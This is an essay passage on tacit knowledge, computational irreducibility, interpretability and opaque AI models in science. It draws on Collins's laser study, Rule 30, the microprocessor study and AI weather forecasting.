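If Polanyi is right, a chain of explanation works only while there are trained people to read it. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that if institutions use AI systems in place of doctoral students, they may eventually have too few people who can evaluate those systems. Doctoral students learn habits and intuitions from their supervisors that nobody can fully document, including "a feel for when results are trustworthy". The shortage is a prediction, but the skill is real,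 and the referees of the First Proof solutions caught serious errors partly because they knew which steps were difficult.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge by studying how physicists learned to build a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The laser was a good test because it was easy to tell who had succeeded.

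Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from others through visits, telephone calls and staff exchanges. In two cases, people described failing to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

Even people who had built working lasers did not know which details mattered. One physicist realised from earlier experience that a laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. Another group supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory could not make the electrodes. A second filed them roughly into shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these laboratories' lasers worked.

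Collins concluded that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, which may be impossible to formulate even in principle. His evidence supports the weaker claim that scientists' written accounts had gaps. Some gaps were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. Other gaps were facts that nobody had noticed yet. Once someone knows that banister rail will do, they can pass it on in one sentence. A journal later published instructions with scale drawings and part numbers, though an American laboratory that followed them began by telephoning the authors.

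Some skills take much longer to spread. Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire about 20 years before Western laboratories managed to repeat the measurements in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

These cases weaken Leahy's reply, because scientists also learn by watching and working with one another. Leahy said that much human thinking takes place in tools and institutions, which must be simple enough for people to use. Collins also came to believe that much tacit knowledge is located in society, as Taber explains in a review of Collins's 2010 book, but Collins did not think this made the knowledge explicit. For instance, a field may have a shared sense of when a small sample is acceptable without anyone having written it down.

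Greenberg's point about defending results is better supported. A physicist could not write complete instructions for building the laser, but anyone in the room could see whether it worked.

### Whether discovery follows a method

The physicist Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, doubts that science follows a set process at all. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, he argued that people can reduce some of it to methods that produce insight. But scientists apply the methods they know wherever those work, so they get stuck where the methods fail. Many people then have to try different ideas.

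Nielsen gives the example of Uranus and Mercury. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the difference. Nielsen thinks nobody could have known in advance which problem was due to an unseen planet and which to a flaw in Newton's theory.

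Scientists can lay out an argument in steps without having a method for discovering which argument to try. Anyone can now follow the reasoning that led astronomers to Neptune, and the equally clear reasoning that led them to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

How scientists choose between theories is a harder case for Greenberg and Leahy. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Copernicus's Sun-centred model was at first less accurate than the old one and no simpler. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year, but astronomers did not measure this shift until 1838, long after they had accepted that the Earth moves. Nielsen admitted that he did not entirely know how anyone could have told that Copernicus was right. His partial answer is that Newton later explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with a single theory. People can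 state and examine this reason, but Newton published his theory more than a century after Copernicus. Copernicus's earliest supporters must have relied partly on judgement, so intuition can help to justify a theory as well as to discover it.

Computers can make some discoveries by following fixed steps. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* describes a 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*, which treated discovery as a series of problems for programs to solve. The book's programs rediscovered many laws of physics and chemistry. One of them, BACON, used two simple rules: it considered the ratio of two quantities if they rose together, and their product if one rose as the other fell.

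Suppose the program has each planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, as a multiple of the Earth's, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*, in years:

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P* | *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and its orbital period (*P*) rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup>. The result is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

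Every step is easy to follow, but people had already chosen the two quantities and supplied accurate figures. Doing this was much of the difficulty for Kepler. The Cosmos Institute describes the book's method as general in theory but limited in practice.

### Agents that exchange more than language

Leahy's constraint comes from the limits of human communication, so it need not apply to AI systems. He accepted in the interview that a program might do science without simple steps if it passed large arrays of numbers between all its parts.

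AI agents can already exchange much more than words. A language model that chooses each word from a list of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits per word, because 2<sup>17</sup> is roughly 131,000. If it instead sends the activations behind that word, these might consist of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. That is more than 7,000 times as many, though much of this may be redundant.

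In 2025 Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li passed activations directly from one language model to another. On some tasks the models did up to 27% better than when they exchanged text, and used less than a quarter of the computation. Developers therefore have a practical reason to let agents communicate this way. If they do, the steps between agents would not have to be simple enough for a person to follow.

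The constraint would apply again when the agents needed something from people. A chemist can't make a molecule from a list of activations, so the agents would have to give her its structure. She could test the molecule, but she couldn't learn from the agents' messages why they had chosen it. Developers decide whether agents work like this, and the complexity of science doesn't force them to build agents that do.

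Even if agents communicated only in language, people might not be able to follow them. Each line of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis obeys simple rules, but nobody could read all 17 million lines. Leahy's argument implies a limit on how complicated each message can be, but not on how many messages there are. A large team of agents can produce millions in a few weeks, far more than a human scientist could write in a lifetime.

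### A one-line rule with no known shortcut

The claim about nature itself is that some phenomena have no short explanation. It helps to distinguish a short description from a short calculation.

A sequence is *compressible* if a shorter description is enough to produce it. For example, "01 repeated a million times" describes two million digits. Most possible sequences are not compressible. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of binary digits can be shortened by ten digits or more, because there are far fewer short descriptions than sequences. If observations of nature were like a typical sequence, nobody could find laws in them.

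The physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a different obstacle, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its later states with much less effort than it takes to run the process. Even a process with a very short description can be irreducible.

Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a *cellular automaton*, which is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell is 0 or 1. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, gives the rule as a formula, which in words is

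new cell = left ⊕ (centre ∨ right)

Here "left", "centre" and "right" are the three nearest cells in the row above. The symbol ∨ gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, the rule produces:

```
step 0            1
step 1          1 1 1
step 2        1 1 0 0 1
step 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
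```

At step 2, the three cells above the middle cell are all 1, so centre ∨ right is 1 and the middle cell is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

The middle column of Rule 30's pattern begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it doesn't settle into a repeating pattern in the first billion steps. Finding the middle cell at step *n* by running the rule takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> single-cell updates, or a trillion for step one million. He offered a prize for determining whether the effort must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

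As far as anyone knows, running the rule is the only general way to find these cells, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) shows that people can quickly look up cells along a diagonal of the pattern once they have a suitable description of that diagonal. Producing the description is a separate problem, and the paper does not prove a minimum amount of work for finding a cell in the middle column.

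Even a complicated pattern can have a shortcut. Rule 90 differs from Rule 30 only in that the new cell is left ⊕ right. It also produces an intricate pattern from a single 1. But whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the row contains just two 1s, each that many places from the start. After 1,024 steps, they are 1,024 places to the left and right, so we can write down that row without calculating the rows in between.

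Rule 30 is therefore a poor example of something that nobody can lay out in steps. Anyone can trace a cell's value to the three cells above it, and trace those to the row before. This explanation is complete and every step is trivial, but it is very long.

People can also explain some facts about the whole pattern without computing it step by step. Condrey proves that if the starting row has a finite number of 1s, and at least one, no column ever becomes permanently 0 or permanently 1. Erica Jen had proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left. If both repeated, everything to their left would repeat too, which is impossible given how the pattern starts. These proofs cover infinitely many steps, but they don't help a person work out whether the middle cell at step one million is 0 or 1.

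### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In natural science, researchers usually don't know the rule, so when they fail to find a short explanation, they can't tell whether one exists. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording investigated this difficulty in a 2017 study, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers.

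They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors while it ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor at every moment, which neuroscientists cannot do with the cells of a human brain. They then tried several standard neuroscience methods.

One method imitated studies of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn to see which games would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and each game uses a different mixture of these. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this result that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

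Another method was to look for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the latest point drawn on the screen. Some were strongly related to it even though they had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that searched for patterns across all the transistors picked out signals related to the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording could recognise these as meaningful because they already knew how the chip worked.

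The methods found real structure in the data but did not lead to the explanation an engineer would give, which describes the chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form circuits that add and store numbers, and these circuits carry out the instructions that make up a game.

This is a warning to interpretability researchers as well as neuroscientists, because both record a system's activity and disable its parts. It is also a problem for the view that some phenomena are too complex to explain. Someone who knew only the results of these methods might have wrongly concluded that the chip had no explanation a person could follow.

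Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison has a limit. People designed the chip in layers, partly so that they could understand it. Brains evolved, and training programs set the weights of neural networks, so brains and neural networks may not have parts that are as easy to understand.

### Forecasts that people score every day

In weather forecasting, people have achieved a lot without following how each result is produced. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them.

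An AI model learns from past weather instead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of records. It uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, and 40 of these steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The Centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025.

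Forecasters can score such a model every day. If it predicts 18, 21 and 25 °C for three cities and the temperatures turn out to be 17, 23 and 24 °C, its errors are 1, −2 and 1. A common measure is the square root of the average squared error:

√((1 + 4 + 1)/3) ≈ 1.4 °C

Forecasting centres compare their forecasts with the actual weather across the whole globe and at several heights in the atmosphere. They soon have thousands of results and would notice within weeks if a model became less accurate. Few sciences can test predictions so quickly, so AI's success in forecasting is weaker support for using opaque models in fields such as climate science, where the outcome may be decades away.

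A model with good forecast scores can also be wrong about how the weather works. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow quickly. This is known as the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that one AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce this rapid early growth. A scientist who used the model to estimate the limit might greatly overestimate it.

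Other tests were more encouraging. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave the same model the kind of simplified situations meteorologists use to study theory, such as steady heating over the tropics. The model responded realistically, although it had not trained on such cases. They could not follow its computation either, but they could test it because meteorologists have a theory of the atmosphere that is much simpler than any forecast.

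### Explaining by layers

The best reply to the claim about nature is based on such theories. An explanation answers a particular question and can leave out whatever makes no difference to the answer. A complex system may therefore have explanations that people can follow, even if nobody could follow a full account of it.

A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and nobody could track them all. But if someone halves the volume of a gas and keeps its temperature the same, the molecules hit the walls twice as often, so the pressure doubles. We can explain this without knowing where any molecule is. The explanation also relies on an *idealisation*, an assumption known to be false that keeps the account simple. Here the assumption is that molecules are points that do not attract one another. Physicists can explain why the prediction fails at very high pressure, where the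 size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter.

In 1962, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon suggested that this approach often works because many complex systems consist of parts that interact strongly internally but only weakly with one another. A physiologist can explain how the heart and lungs work together without describing every chemical reaction in their cells.

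Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried something similar on cellular automata in the 2000s. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that correctly predicted the coarser pattern. They studied all 256 automata of the same simple type as Rule 30, using blocks of up to four cells. They found a coarser rule for 240 of them, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, but they found none for Rule 30.

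This result supports the reply, with two qualifications. A coarser rule may leave out most of what happens, so it helps only with questions about what it keeps. Grouping also doesn't always work. It failed for Rule 30, although larger blocks or another way of grouping might succeed.

The same reasoning applies to training neural networks. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training has three features of complex natural systems. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each adjustment affects later ones, and the course of training depends on the data. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity of training may be impossible to remove.

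They compare the first feature to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny difference decides which way it rolls. It may be impossible to predict which side the ball will roll down, but it is easy to explain why it won't stay on the ridge. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for the exact weights of a network than for broader facts, such as how quickly training reaches a good result.

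If an AI model already predicts a phenomenon well, researchers could look for a simpler account inside it. Nielsen writes that AlphaFold may be a useful model that explains nothing, a source of many small explanations that researchers can extract, or a new kind of object that people can't read but can combine with others or reduce to something simpler. He suggests repeatedly looking for a simpler model that keeps most of the accuracy.

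Patel doubted that simplifying a trained network would lead to a new theory. Before Copernicus, he said, researchers who simplified a network trained on the planets' positions would have found a tidier version of the old Earth-centred system. His worry seems justified, because the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did so without using Newton's law. Nielsen replied that a complicated model can be a stage on the way to a simple one. Einstein had a reason to look for a new theory of gravity, because Newton's allowed influences to travel faster than light, which special relativity rules out. To find a new theory, researchers may need a conflict like this as well as a demand for simplicity.

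### What would count against explaining by layers

Someone who defends explanation by layers can always say that scientists have not yet found the right level. To make that claim testable, researchers could choose a question in advance, state how accurate an answer has to be, and compare the best account a person can follow with the best opaque model on new cases. If the opaque model stayed far ahead after years of serious work on simpler accounts, that would count against the claim. The evidence would be stronger if the model kept its lead in conditions unlike those in its training data, because it would then be less likely to be relying on coincidences in those data.

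The question of why one woman is taller than another comes close to being too complex to answer in steps. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues analysed the DNA of 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 genetic variants associated with height, which together accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Each variant typically has a tiny effect, so the genetic part of the answer may be a sum of thousands of small contributions, and any shorter answer may be much less accurate.

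Broader questions about height do have answers that people can follow. Many of the variants lie near genes involved in the growth of the skeleton, and biologists can explain how bones lengthen during childhood and why they stop. The reply would fail for a whole field only if the field's broad questions also had no answers that people could follow. Jeannot fears a future like this, in which AI systems produce theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand.

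Even then, scientists could not be certain that no simpler account exists. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every sequence, so there is no general test for whether a set of observations has a shorter explanation. The microprocessor study also shows that capable researchers with complete data can miss an explanation that other people already have. If people using different methods repeatedly failed to find a simpler account in a particular field, that would be good evidence against the reply in that field, but a new idea could still overturn that conclusion.
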